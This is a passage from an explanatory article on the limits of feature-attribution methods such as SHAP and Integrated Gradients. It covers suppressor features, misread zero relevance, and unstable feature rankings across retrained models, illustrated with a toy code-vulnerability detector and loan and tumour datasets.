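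A large value also doesn't show that the feature is related to what the network predicts. Suppose one feature counts all the calls in a snippet and another counts only the harmless ones. A detector can subtract the second from the first to get the number of dangerous calls. With five calls, three of them harmless, the relevance values from a zero baseline are 5 and −3. If harmless calls are equally common in safe and vulnerable code, their number alone is no evidence of safety, despite its relevance of −3. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that gradients, LRP, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give suppressors relevance. These values correctly describe the detector, which does use the number of harmless calls, but they are wrong as a description of vulnerable code.

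A relevance of **zero** is easy to over-interpret. If we change the detector's weight on the first token from −2 to −1.5, the score becomes

3·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 1.5·x1

The snippet (1, 1) has a score of 1.5. Adding the first token to an empty snippet lowers the score by 1.5, while adding it to a snippet with the second token raises the score from 0 to 1.5. The Shapley value averages these two changes and gives the first token zero, as does Integrated Gradients. A network can therefore use a feature that has zero relevance, although these methods give zero to any feature the network ignores completely, provided that the Shapley values use independent replacement.

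Researchers have relied on the faulty inference in medicine. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that some of the rules for admitting patients to the trials had no effect on the survival results. That may be true, but the values don't establish it. Repeating the analysis with each of those rules removed in turn would test it directly.

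In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever supplies an explanation should include a card stating what users may conclude from it. In one example, a refused loan applicant is advised to save 100 Deutschmarks. The card adds that this advice holds only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that changing jobs may alter the decision. For SHAP, they propose showing several explanations, so that users can see how stable they are, and stating whether the values are connected to the prediction. They consider such a connection possible only if the network has no strong interactions. A card for the detector's −0.5 could add that the score falls from 1 to 0 without the first token.

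### Correlated features and retraining

People also use relevance values to find out which features matter in general, such as which signs of vulnerable code a detector has learned. Training the same kind of model again can change these conclusions.

Caraker and colleagues consider rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, such as the average size of their SHAP values over many inputs. They list three requirements for a ranking:

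- **Faithful:** if a model relies more on one feature than on another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
- **Complete:** for any two features, the ranking puts one above the other. (This has nothing to do with the summation property.)

No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once if two equally acceptable models rank a pair of features in opposite orders. Suppose two tokens always occur together in the training data. One training run produces a detector with the score 4·x1, and another produces one with the score 4·x2. The detectors give the same score to every real snippet, but the first relies only on the first token and the second only on the second. A complete ranking must put one token higher, say the first. A stable ranking must then do so for both detectors. But a ranking faithful to 4·x2 must put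 the second token higher, which is a contradiction.

Correlation makes such opposite models likely but doesn't guarantee them. In data on 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but Caraker and colleagues found no instability, because age was about three times as important as credit history length. In data on breast tumours, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 were almost equally important, and which one ranked higher was close to random from one retrained model to the next.

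To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of correlated features, three or more of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about the pair's order. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

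They describe 68% as a lower bound because 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair. But checking many pairs produces false alarms. If a pair's true rate of disagreement is only 5%, there is still about an 8% chance that three or more of 20 models will disagree, and a large dataset can have hundreds of correlated pairs. A single unstable pair is enough to count toward the 68%, even if both features rank near the bottom, so the figure doesn't show how often the most important feature changes.

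Their remedy is to train many models and average the importance values. In simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced changes of order to below 1%. The two measures of tumour size still changed order 30% of the time with averages of 25 models. The rate fell to zero with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so there was only one average and its order could not change. Averaging also loses faithfulness to individual models, in addition to completeness, because the average can show a tie when a model clearly relies more on one of the features.

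### What carries over to one network

The 77 datasets were tables, and the models were sets of decision trees. Neural networks may well be less stable. When Caraker and colleagues retrained a small network on the tumour data, 87% of feature pairs changed order in more than a tenth of cases, compared with 37% for the trees. Random variation in SHAP explains little of this, since repeating the calculation on one fixed network reordered only 11% of pairs that often. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings, found that the relevance maps of networks with different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52, although all the networks performed well.

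A relevance vector can still be correct for its own network, as (4, 0) is for 4·x1 and (0, 4) is for 4·x2. An analyst who wants to know why the installed detector flagged a snippet needs that detector's vector, and an average over 25 retrained detectors would explain a warning that none of them gave. Retraining matters if the analyst wants to conclude that the first token is a sign of vulnerable code and the second isn't.

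The explanation a person receives can depend on which model is in use. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues trained 25 models to decide on loans. For 43% of the refused applicants, the main reason for the refusal depended on the model.

Caraker and colleagues argue more generally that rankings for single predictions are, on average, at least as unstable as overall rankings. They assume that averaging over inputs leaves the gap between two features unchanged, which needn't be true. Suppose one token scores far higher than another in half of the snippets and far lower in the rest. Every retrained detector could rank the two tokens the same way in each snippet, while their overall scores are nearly tied and their overall order changes with each training run.
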